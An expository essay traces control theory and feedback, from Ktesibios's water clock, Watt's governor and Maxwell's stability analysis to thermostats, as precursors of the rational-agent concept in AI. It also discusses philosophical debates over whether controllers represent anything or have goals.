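# Feedback control and optimal action as precursors of the rational agent in AI

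## Feedback, controllers and rational agents

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with keeping a system in a desired state, or bringing it there as efficiently as possible, by acting on it while it runs. The short history in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition, 2020) starts with a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria fitted with a flow regulator around 250 BCE. It goes on to Cornelis Drebbel's thermostat, James Watt's governor for the steam engine and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who founded the mathematical theory in 1868. Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name only in 1955. It usually aims to build a rational agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts so as to do as well as it can expect to by some measure. On paper the two subjects look very similar, because each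 has something that senses, something that acts, and a standard for judging the result.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a driver is keeping a car in the middle of its lane while a steady wind pushes it to the right. The driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel a little to the left, then looks again and eases the wheel or turns it further. The car's position at each look depends on both the wind and the driver's earlier steering. Choosing actions based on measurements that earlier actions have affected is feedback, and engineers call such an arrangement a closed loop.

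The car is the plant, the engineers' word for a system to be controlled. The driver is the controller, the part that turns measurements into actions. The middle of the lane is the set point, the position the driver wants the car to hold, and the error is the difference between the set point and the position the driver measures. The wind is a disturbance, an outside influence on the plant that the controller does not choose.

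In a simplified version of the loop, turning the wheel moves the car straight sideways, and the wind pushes it 10 cm to the right every second. Once a second the driver measures the offset $y$ and steers back by half of it, so the next offset is $y + 10 - 0.5y$. Starting from the centre, the car drifts to 10 cm, then 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20, where the correction cancels the wind. The car never returns to the centre, but it stays in its lane, and the driver doesn't need to know how strong the wind is. If the wind rises to 14 cm a second, the car settles at 28 cm.

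The factor of one half is the gain, which measures how strongly the action responds to the error. A gain of 1 holds the car closer, at 10 cm. A gain of 2.5 gives successive offsets of 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 and 34.4 cm, and the swings keep growing until the car leaves the road. A system is stable if deviations stay bounded or die out. In this toy example, each second multiplies the deviation from the settling point by one minus the gain, so deviations die out only for gains between 0 and 2.

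Open-loop control acts without observing the results. A driver with closed eyes could hold the wheel at an angle calculated beforehand to cancel a push of 10 cm a second. As long as the wind kept to 10 cm, the car would have no offset, and this driver would do better than the feedback driver. At 14 cm, the car would slide another 4 cm every second and be 2.4 metres off after a minute, and nothing would correct it. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of the model (a description of how the plant responds to actions) and of the forecast of the disturbance. A toaster on a timer works this way, and so does the dung beetle in an example from Russell and Norvig. If the ball of dung it is carrying to plug its nest is taken away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

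Real steering is more complicated than the toy version because turning the wheel changes the car's heading, which then changes its position. Two cars at the same spot in the lane may therefore move differently. The state of the plant is the set of variables that, together with future actions and disturbances, determine how the plant will evolve. For a car, the state includes at least position, heading and speed.

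The objective is the quantity the designer wants to minimise or maximise. Here it might be the square of the offset plus a penalty for each turn of the wheel, added up over the journey. Control engineers usually write objectives as costs and minimise them. A device can use feedback without optimising, and vice versa. The driver who steers back by half the offset is using feedback but only following a rule, while the driver with closed eyes may have calculated the best possible angle without ever looking to see the result.

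### The rational agent

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Actuators are the parts that carry out actions, such as motors or, in a program, the commands that write a file. An agent's percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. For each possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action expected to score highest on a performance measure, given that sequence and the agent's initial knowledge.

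The running example in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It sucks up dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. If it correctly senses its position and the dirt beneath it, clean squares stay clean, and the performance measure awards one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, then no other agent has a higher expected score, so the cleaner is rational. If each movement also loses a point, the same cleaner running the same program is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

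So rationality in this sense is a relation between behaviour and a performance measure, and the measure need not be inside the machine. Russell and Norvig accept this, writing that machines have no desires of their own and that the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the user.

Nearly everything satisfies the first half of the definition. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists thermostats and corporations among the things that can be treated as agents. According to the textbook, one could even describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would hardly help anyone understand it. A steam-engine governor therefore easily counts as an agent, but calling it a rational agent is a stronger claim.

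An agent that cannot be sure what its actions will lead to needs a way to compare them. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a driver can take a high bridge or a valley road. The bridge has a utility of 100 if it is open and 20 if the wind has closed it, while the valley road has a certain utility of 85. If the chance of closure is 10%, the bridge's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, so a driver who maximises expected utility takes it. If the chance is 30%, the bridge's expected utility is only 76, and the valley road is better.

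Russell's essay traces this way of choosing from Antoine Arnauld, who proposed maximising expected value in 1662, through Daniel Bernoulli, who replaced money with utility in 1738, to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. A choice is judged by what the agent could know at the time, so a driver who accepts a 10% chance that the bridge is shut, and then finds it shut, has not made a mistake.

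It also gives a reason to gather information. If there is a 30% risk that the bridge is closed, and a traffic bulletin could tell the driver beforehand whether it is open, listening to the bulletin would raise the driver's expectation from 85 to 95.5. Russell and Norvig call this information gathering and count it as part of rationality. Under the toy steering rule, the driver reads the offset and responds, but never acts to get better information.

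### One problem, two fields

The two vocabularies line up almost term for term.

| In the car | Control engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Controller | Agent |
| The car | Plant | Part of the environment |
| The wind | Disturbance | Part of the environment |
| The view of the lane marking | Measurement | Percept |
| The rule for turning the wheel | Control law | Policy, or agent function |
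| What counts as driving well | Cost, to minimise | Reward, utility or performance measure, to maximise |

Russell and Norvig write that modern control theory, especially stochastic optimal control, in which chance affects how the plant evolves, aims to design systems that optimise a function over time. They say this "roughly matches the standard model of AI", by which they mean machines that behave optimally for an objective people have given them. The fourth edition describes control theorists as *maximising* a cost function, which must be a slip, since the aim is to keep costs low. In his essay, Russell describes them as minimising it.

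In symbols, the control engineer looks for the policy that minimises the expected total cost

$$E\Big[\sum_t c(x_t, u_t)\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ is the action and $c$ is the cost of being in that state and taking that action. A standard AI formulation looks for the policy that maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are again state and action, $r$ is a reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write each reward as minus a cost and, apart from the discount (which control engineers sometimes use too), this is the same problem. Both fields attack it with the same equation, due to the mathematician Richard Bellman.

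The rational agent matches *optimal* control specifically, but much practical control involves no calculation of what is best. The toy driver, for example, just steers back by half the offset. Some of the most famous feedback devices are therefore less like the rational agent than the equations suggest.

Russell and Norvig attribute the separation of control theory and AI to the mathematics each group knew and the problems that went with it. Calculus and matrix algebra suit systems that can be described by a fixed set of continuous variables. A car's position, heading and speed, for example, change smoothly, so one can ask how much a slightly larger turn of the wheel would alter the offset. Chess moves, however, are discrete, and a conversation has no fixed list of variables. AI's founders wanted to work on language, vision and symbolic planning, and they took up logic and computation partly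 to escape the limits of the older tools.

Histories of the period support much of this. AI took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and Roberto Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007) examines what the workshop's organisers had seen in computers before then. One of them, Claude Shannon, wrote in 1950 that general-purpose computers could work on chess positions, circuits and words, whereas earlier machines had worked on numbers. Russell and Norvig describe the same attraction.

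But Cordeschi also finds feedback inside the new programs. In the early 1950s, Anthony Oettinger wrote one that simulated a child on a shopping errand. It tried shops at random until it found the article, stored the shop's location, and went straight there the next time. The program depended on conditional branching, which means doing one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. Cordeschi likens this to the behaviour of an analogue feedback device. The comparison fits Oettinger's program well but seems loose as a general claim, because a branch may test a number that has nothing to do with any earlier action.

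John McCarthy, who chose the name "artificial intelligence", gave less tidy reasons than the textbook's about thirty years later, in a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the new term was meant partly to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made famous. McCarthy thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. He also credited Dartmouth with first publicly emphasizing programming computers as the key to AI, whereas Wiener, von Neumann and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had thought in other terms. This explanation differs from the textbook's, since programmers can make a digital computer do calculus, and a preference for programs over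 special-purpose machines therefore does not determine which mathematics to use.

Cyberneticists also attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws largely on the handwritten notes of people who were there. Ashby gave a talk on 23 July about the homeostat, a machine that changes its own connections until it becomes stable. Julian Bigelow, who had written with Wiener on purpose and feedback, spoke on 15 August. Wiener does not appear on Ray Solomonoff's list of those who came. According to the notes, Ashby and McCarthy agreed that the real problem was search, though Ashby had fewer ideas about how to speed it up. Grace Solomonoff describes a shift of emphasis from neural networks and numerical methods towards symbols, among people who were still talking to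 each other. The historian Ronald Kline, who used unpublished archives for *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), likewise calls the relationships between the fields in the 1950s "complex".

Russell and Norvig's explanation therefore looks right about the subject matter but incomplete about the motives. It is also dated in one respect, because engineers now build language models largely from matrix multiplications and train them with calculus, the tools that AI's founders found too confining for language.

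### Six questions to ask of a device

A governor can be described in the same notation as a rational agent without being one. How close a device comes to being a rational agent depends on the answers to more specific questions, and the car is a first illustration of each.

- Does the device have a goal? The driver wants to be in the middle of the lane. A mechanical linkage that steered back by half the offset would hold the car equally well, and it is not obvious whether the goal would then belong to the linkage or only to the person who built it.
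- Does it need a model of the plant? The feedback driver managed without knowing the strength of the wind. The driver with closed eyes needed to know it exactly.
- Does it act on beliefs? In fog the driver sees the lane marking only now and then, and between glimpses has to steer by an estimate of where the car probably is.
- Does it still work when the model behind its design is wrong? Engineers call this robustness. A gain of 0.5 is safe in the toy car, but in a car whose steering responds five times as sharply the same habit amounts to a gain of 2.5, and the swings grow.
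- Does it learn? Russell and Norvig describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. The wasp has feedback, since it responds to where the caterpillar now is, but it never learns that the plan is failing.
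- Who sets the objective, and what happens if they set it badly? Reward the vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up, and the best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A designer can repair that particular measure by rewarding clean floors, but Russell doubts that people can write down complete and correct objectives for machines that act in the real world.

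## The steam-engine governor: correcting errors without a model

A water clock measures time by a steady flow of water, but water runs out of a full vessel faster than out of a nearly empty one. In the third century BCE, Ktesibios solved this by using a float to keep the supply vessel at a constant level. Philon of Byzantium used the same method to keep the oil level in a lamp constant, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Pre-History of Cybernetics*. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, explains the clock using the modern toilet cistern, which works in much the same way. When a flush lowers the water level, the float drops and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and shuts the valve. Moving the float along its rod changes the set point, the level at which the valve shuts.

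### From flywheel to valve

James Watt's governor of 1788 regulates the speed of a steam engine, much as a float regulates the level of water. Early steam engines sped up when the boiler pressure rose and slowed down when they had more work to do, so somebody had to adjust the steam valve by hand. To solve this, Watt used a device that windmills already had, as the philosopher William Bechtel notes in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

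The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. As the arms rise, they move a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. Less steam then reaches the engine, and it slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink and the linkage opens the valve wider.

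The arms respond strongly to small changes in speed. If the linkage offers little resistance, an arm of length $l$ on a spindle turning at angular speed $\omega$ settles at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, where $\cos\theta = g/(l\omega^2)$ and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 30 cm arm hangs at about 34 degrees when the spindle makes 60 turns a minute, and at about 47 degrees when it makes 66. A 10% rise in speed therefore lifts the arm by 13 degrees, which is more than enough to work a valve.

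No part of the governor represents a goal. The builder sets the engine's speed by choosing the length of the arms and adjusting the linkage, but the governor doesn't store that speed or compare it with the actual one. People ask whether such a device still has a purpose, though more often about thermostats than about governors.

The governor doesn't predict anything. It doesn't measure the boiler pressure or the load, so if a mill worker connects ten more looms, the valve stays where it is until the engine begins to slow. A human attendant who saw the looms about to start could open the valve beforehand. But the governor can deal with causes its builder never thought of. Damp coal, a leaking piston and an extra loom all slow the engine, and the governor responds to the slowing the same way each time.

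### The error that remains

Suppose the engine is running at the intended speed when someone connects more machinery. The engine now needs more steam to drive the extra load, so the valve must stay wider open. But the linkage holds the valve wider open only while the balls hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs slower. If the engine returned to its old speed, the valve would return to its old opening, which is now too small. So the engine settles at a speed somewhat below the intended one.

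Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), wrote this as an equation. With $v$ for the actual speed and $V$ for the normal speed, it reads

$$M\frac{dv}{dt} = P - R - F(v - V).$$

Here $P$ is the driving power, $R$ is the resistance, $M$ measures how hard it is to speed the machine up or slow it down, and $F$ is the gain. At a steady speed the left-hand side is zero, which gives

$$v = V + \frac{P-R}{F}.$$

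If the resistance exceeds the driving power by 5 units and the gain is 10, the engine runs 5/10 = 0.5 units too slow. The car in the previous section settled away from the centre of its lane for the same reason. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error. Raising the gain to 100 would cut the error to 0.05, but no finite gain can eliminate the error caused by a steady disturbance.

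Maxwell, following the engineer C. W. Siemens, thought devices with this defect should be called moderators and kept the word "governor" for those that bring the speed all the way back to normal. Watt's governor is therefore a moderator in Maxwell's terms.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin designed one of Maxwell's true governors. It controlled the spinning of a coil in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's catalogue entry, *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*. In the governor, a spinning piece rubs against a loose wheel. The friction turns the wheel one way, a hanging weight pulls it the other way, and the two balance only at the normal speed. While the machine runs too fast, the wheel keeps turning and tightening a brake, and while it runs too slowly, the wheel turns back and loosens the brake. At the normal speed,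 the wheel can stay at rest with the brake at any setting.

This is called integral action because the wheel's position depends on the sum of past errors. When the extra load of 5 units arrives, the wheel turns back until the brake has eased by exactly 5 units, and it stays there with no error left. The wheel's position now reflects the size of the load, though nobody has measured it, which raises the question of whether the wheel is a crude model of the load.

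Maxwell found that an idealised version of the machine makes up the turns it loses to a disturbance. Once the motion settles, the shaft is in the position it would have reached without the disturbance.

### Hunting

Raising the gain and adding integral action both reduce the lasting error, but too much of either can cause hunting, in which the speed swings above and below the intended value instead of settling. Governed engines were prone to hunting, which mattered because England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a University of Illinois lecture. Maxwell reports that when Jenkin's governor was adjusted to regulate faster and faster, it eventually broke into "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk.

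Jenkin's loose wheel shows how this happens. While the engine runs too fast, the wheel tightens the brake. When the speed has fallen back to normal, the brake is still tight, so the engine keeps slowing and drops below normal speed. The wheel then turns back and loosens the brake until the speed is normal again, but by then the brake is too loose and the engine speeds up past normal. The swings may shrink or grow, depending on the machine.

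Maxwell wrote that inventors took little notice of these oscillations because they paid attention only to how their machines were designed to act. He treated any small deviation from steady running as a sum of terms that change over time like $e^{st}$. The possible values of $s$ are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the machine's inertia, friction and gains. A term dies away if the real part of its root is negative and grows if it is positive. Complex roots come in pairs and produce oscillations. The machine is therefore stable, in the sense that every small deviation dies out, only if all the roots have negative real parts.

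For Jenkin's governor the polynomial is a cubic, which in modern notation is

$$s^3 + a_2 s^2 + a_1 s + a_0.$$

Maxwell's condition for stability amounts to requiring that all three coefficients are positive and that

$$a_2 a_1 > a_0.$$

The inequality comes from the borderline case, where an oscillation of frequency $\omega$ neither grows nor shrinks, so $s = i\omega$. Setting the cubic to zero at this value gives $a_0 = a_2\omega^2$ from the real part and $\omega^2 = a_1$ from the imaginary part, so $a_0 = a_2 a_1$. If $a_0$ is any larger, the oscillation grows.

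In Jenkin's governor the coefficients are

$$a_2 = \frac{F}{M} + \frac{Y}{B}, \qquad a_1 = \frac{FY}{MB}, \qquad a_0 = \frac{FG}{MB}.$$

$F$ and $M$ mean the same as before. $B$ is the inertia of the loose wheel and the parts that move with it, $G$ is the braking that each unit of the wheel's movement adds, and $Y$ is the viscous friction on the wheel.

If $M$, $B$, $F$ and $G$ all equal 1, the condition becomes $Y(1+Y) > 1$, so $Y$ must exceed about 0.62. With $Y = 1$, each full swing is a little over a third the size of the one before. With $Y = 0.5$, each full swing is about 40% larger than the one before, even though every coefficient is positive. In a real machine, the growth stops when the governor reaches the limits of its movement.

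With no friction on the wheel, $a_1$ is zero and the condition fails whatever the other values are. So the idealised governor that makes up every lost turn could not run steadily. Maxwell proposed hanging the weight in a viscous liquid if the lubricant in the bearings did not supply enough friction. The added friction can steady the governor even though it slows its response.

Maxwell could not solve the general problem. When he combined Jenkin's governor with one by William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), he got a fifth-degree equation. He found two conditions the combination had to meet but could not show they were sufficient, although engineers had already built and used such a governor. He hoped mathematicians would take up the subject. Edward Routh found the general criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895, according to *Feedback Control*.

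### A measurement one step late

A controller that uses out-of-date measurements can cause the same trouble, and the arithmetic is much simpler. Let $x(t)$ be the amount by which an engine is running too fast at step $t$. At each step the controller reduces the speed by $k$ times the measured error, so that

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t).$$

With a gain of $k = 1.2$, each error is −0.2 times the one before. An initial error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. The controller overcorrects slightly at each step, but the error still shrinks to a fifth of its previous size.

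Now suppose that the measurement arrives one step late:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-1).$$

If the engine has been running 10 too fast for two steps, the next errors are −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1 and −25.5. After the first correction the engine is already 2 too slow, but the controller is still using the old reading of 10, so it slows the engine by another 12. The swings grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 10%, per step on average. The one-step delay lowers the limit on the gain from 2 to 1.

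Each of the controller's actions looks sensible on its own. When the latest reading shows that the engine is too fast, the controller slows it. The harm comes from repetition, because each correction changes the readings on which later corrections depend. The driver choosing between the bridge and the valley road chose only once, so there was no loop and nothing could oscillate. A theory of one-off decisions therefore doesn't need to cover stability.

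Theories of sequential decisions can handle the problem if the state includes corrections whose effects have not yet shown up in the measurements. In the example, a controller that stored its last correction could subtract it from the late reading to calculate the engine's present error, and could then safely use a gain of 1.2. But it would need a small model of how the engine responds to corrections, which Watt's governor lacks.

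### Does the governor represent anything?

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example in cognitive science with his article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He was arguing against the view that the mind is a kind of digital computer that manipulates internal symbols representing the world. To apply this view to a steam engine, he imagined a computational governor, whose steps Hutson (2021) lists in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*. The device measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure and calculates how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve to achieve that. Then it moves the valve and starts again.

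Watt's governor does the job without any of these calculations. It has no symbols and no sequence of separate steps, since the arms and the engine affect each other all the time. Van Gelder used it to show that a task may seem to require calculation when it doesn't, though he didn't claim that the governor thinks. He concluded that competent behaviour need not involve computation or representation, and he thought the governor "preferable to the Turing machine", an abstract model of a digital computer, "as a landmark for models of cognition" (quoted by Bechtel in *Representing Time of Day*, 2011).

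The natural objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder admitted that this idea was attractive but thought it misleading, while Bechtel defends it. On Bechtel's account, a representation carries information about one thing for something else to use. The angle of the arms carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information.

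Van Gelder pointed out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that they rely on the idea of representation without using the word. Watt added the arms because the speed of a flywheel cannot directly open or close a valve. The arms turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use, and anyone who missed this would not understand why they were there.

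Van Gelder also argued that the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine don't correlate properly, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel argued that the lag only means the angle sometimes misrepresents the speed, and that the possibility of being wrong is part of what makes something a representation.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the arm angle and the engine speed continually determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as one standing for the other. Bechtel sees no conflict between mutual influence and representation, and he seems to be right, since a car's speedometer still represents the car's speed when the driver brakes in response to its reading.

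Hutson suggests that people also resist calling the arms a representation because the arms physically push the valve shut, whereas people expect a representation only to carry information. His test is whether the information could be separated from the particular mechanism that carries it. The governor passes, since an electric speed sensor and a motor on the valve could do the same job as the arms. But the test is lenient, because the float in a toilet cistern also passes.

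In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) derived equations in which the governor perceives and acts to minimise prediction error, using a model of the steam engine. They treat this model as an observer's description, not as evidence that Watt put a model inside the device, and they worry that virtually any system can be described this way. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) similarly distinguishes between *being* a model of one's surroundings, as the governor might be, and *having* one.

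Bechtel's reply therefore succeeds, but it establishes only a modest point. The angle of the arms represents roughly how fast the engine is turning now, but not how fast it should turn, what load is coming, or what would happen if the valve opened further. An agent that maximises expected utility has to compare the results of actions it has not taken, so it needs some way to represent things that are not present. Bechtel cites Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's argument that long-range planning and decision-making require higher-level representations than the governor's, though he leaves open how often such representations are necessary.

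Van Gelder's point that the governor regulates an engine without calculating anything is harder to dismiss, and Bechtel agrees that the governor is a more productive model for understanding cognition than the digital computer. But Watt's problem was unusually easy in this respect, because the engine's speed was always available at the turning shaft. With a delay of even one step, the controller must either use a lower gain or store its last correction and use it to estimate a speed it cannot yet measure.

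## The thermostat: does a controller have a goal?

A room thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. In many older models, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and breaks an electrical contact. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a simple thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The two-degree gap stops the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

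Suppose the room cools by 3 degrees an hour with the heating off and warms by 6 degrees an hour with it on. The heating then runs for 20 minutes and stays off for 40. If a colder night doubles the heat loss, it runs for 40 minutes and stays off for 20. The room still swings between 19 and 21 degrees and averages 20. Watt's governor, by contrast, lets an engine run slower under a heavier load. The thermostat fails only if the room loses heat faster than the heating can supply it.

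A thermostat's switching rule predicts everything it does, so it isn't obvious what we add by saying, as people naturally do, that it wants the room at 20 degrees. This description may be more general, since it applies whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or a microchip. But it may also mislead, since a person who wanted a warm room would also shut an open window, while the thermostat only switches the heating.

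### Purpose as corrected error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to make purpose respectable in science again. They thought scientists had given it up mainly because teleology, or explanation by purposes, traditionally required a cause that came after its effect. Feedback requires no such cause, since a thermostat turns on the heating in response to the room's current temperature.

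The paper grew out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor did not succeed, but the problem probably explains why prediction has its own branch in the paper's classification of behaviour. Each row of the table divides the "yes" group of the row above.

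| Question about the behaviour | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object itself supply the energy? | Active | Passive, such as a thrown object |
| Can one interpret it as directed at a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, or random |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback, or teleological, such as a target-seeking torpedo | Non-feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly |
| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, such as a cat heading off a running mouse | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following a source |

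"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A gun has a use, but someone can fire it at random. The paper argues that a target-seeking torpedo is different because seeking the target is intrinsic to how it works.

Their account of purpose was less firm. They started from voluntary action, where a person lifting a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth but not which muscles to contract. They called this purpose a physiological fact. But for objects in general, they said only that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and they conceded that this was vague. They used feedback to make the idea precise, defining teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the difference between the object's present state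 and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose.

A heating system belongs in the same class as the amoeba, since it uses feedback but doesn't predict. The thermostat alone might be classed as passive and stop at the first row, because it only switches energy that stays outside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted objects that control external energy as passive, and gave a soaring bird as their example. So whether the behaviour is purposeful depends on whether the observer counts the boiler as part of the object.

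The comparison between machines and organisms did suggest a medical hypothesis. A machine that steers towards a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly and swing ever more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients whose cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is diseased. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. The swinging is the same kind of oscillation as the hunting of Maxwell's governors, and the feedback explanation works whether or not a governor has purposes.

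### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to nearly every definition in the 1943 paper. The paper defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor pointed out that a perfectly static object surrounded by moving ones would then be behaving. The paper also defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event, but it didn't define "correlation". Taylor noted that the hands of a clock are correlated with each other in the ordinary sense, although the definition was meant to exclude clocks.

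Taylor also objected to the idea of a final condition. A thermostat never reaches one, because the room keeps cycling between 19 and 21 degrees for as long as the system runs. An observer can describe the goal as 20 degrees, as anything from 19 to 21, or as the cycle itself, and the behaviour fits all three descriptions. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Most people would identify a thermostat's goal by looking at the number on the dial, which a person set.

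Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor that October in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that there seemed to be little in the original paper to which he did not "emphatically object", and criticised him for offering no account of purpose of his own. Their reply describes a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

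It makes little difference to the man on the road, who has to jump either way. But the example assumes a purpose from the start and leaves open whether that purpose belongs to the driverless car or to whoever sent it.

Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose, but not that the omission weakened his criticisms. He now explained purpose as a desire for a goal plus a belief, possibly tacit, about how to get it. He also pointed out that people don't need to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do. This is a good objection to a definition that relies entirely on an observer's interpretation, but it has less force against machines, where the question is whether there is any inner purpose to know about.

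Taylor also argued that the thesis was not new. He noted that *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, by Perry, had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry's own provisional definition required more than feedback. The agent had to act as it did because the action agreed with what it expected, and a thermostat doesn't expect anything.

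The 1943 account also has trouble with missing goals, because it places the goal in the surroundings. Someone may search a house for keys that are at the office, and no signal from the keys guides the search. Similarly, a thermostat's dial stays at 20 even if the boiler is broken and the room never reaches that temperature. It therefore seems better to identify the goal with the set point inside the device than with anything outside it.

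### Who sets the set point

The engineer and physicist William Powers built a theory of behaviour, now called perceptual control theory, around this idea. He began work on it in the 1950s with the physicist Robert Clark and the psychologist Robert McFarland. The theory's main claim is that a controller controls what it senses, not what it does. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter by Gary Cziko, illustrates this with a car's cruise control set to 65 miles an hour. The device keeps the speed steady by adding fuel uphill and cutting it downhill, so one can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel it will use.

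Like Watt's governor, the cruise control senses only speed, regardless of what is disturbing it. Similarly, a thermostat controls only the temperature at its own sensor. If someone puts a lamp beneath it, the heating goes off and the room gets cold while the sensor stays warm. "Keep the sensor between 19 and 21 degrees" therefore predicts the thermostat's behavior more accurately than "keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees", even though the occupants care about the room.

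Powers thought that organisms are also made of such loops, but that their set points come from inside them, where higher control systems supply set points to lower ones. In his view, early cyberneticists had missed this difference. An operator can set a cruise control by pressing a button, but a passenger can only ask a taxi driver to slow down, and the driver may speed up out of annoyance.

The distinction between inner and outer set points is real but seems less sharp than Powers made it. Many thermostats follow a timetable that lowers the set point at night, so one part of the machine sets the goal for another. The timetable still comes from a person, but human set points also have outside origins. Evolution shaped the body's temperature control, an infection can raise its set point, and aspirin can lower it again. The taxi driver differs from the thermostat because the driver weighs a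 request against other goals, while the thermostat has no other goals that could make it resist a turn of the dial.

Psychologists took up little of this. Powers (1978) wrote that a cybernetic revolution in psychology had once seemed about to start and still did. He blamed a series of blunders by others, listing the "machine analogy" first. Cziko gives another reason, that digital computers were better suited to the symbolic methods of AI than to continuous feedback.

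### Attributing beliefs to a thermostat

McCarthy kept his distance from cybernetics when he named AI, but he was willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. He ascribed only three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. The thermostat also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since that phrase belongs to the language of the person describing it.

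McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that thermostats can be understood well without beliefs, and he chose them partly to provoke people who regarded such talk as sloppy. His criteria favour the ascription with the fewest beliefs, which rules out beliefs for stones. Complexity alone doesn't make beliefs easier to ascribe, since a car is more complex than a thermostat but harder to ascribe beliefs to.

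When McCarthy's own house got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there or the boiler's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had *tried* to shut off the hot water but *couldn't*, because a valve was stuck. The system had no representation of this failure, so it could not respond to it. McCarthy had to intervene, turning everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting both floors warm up together.

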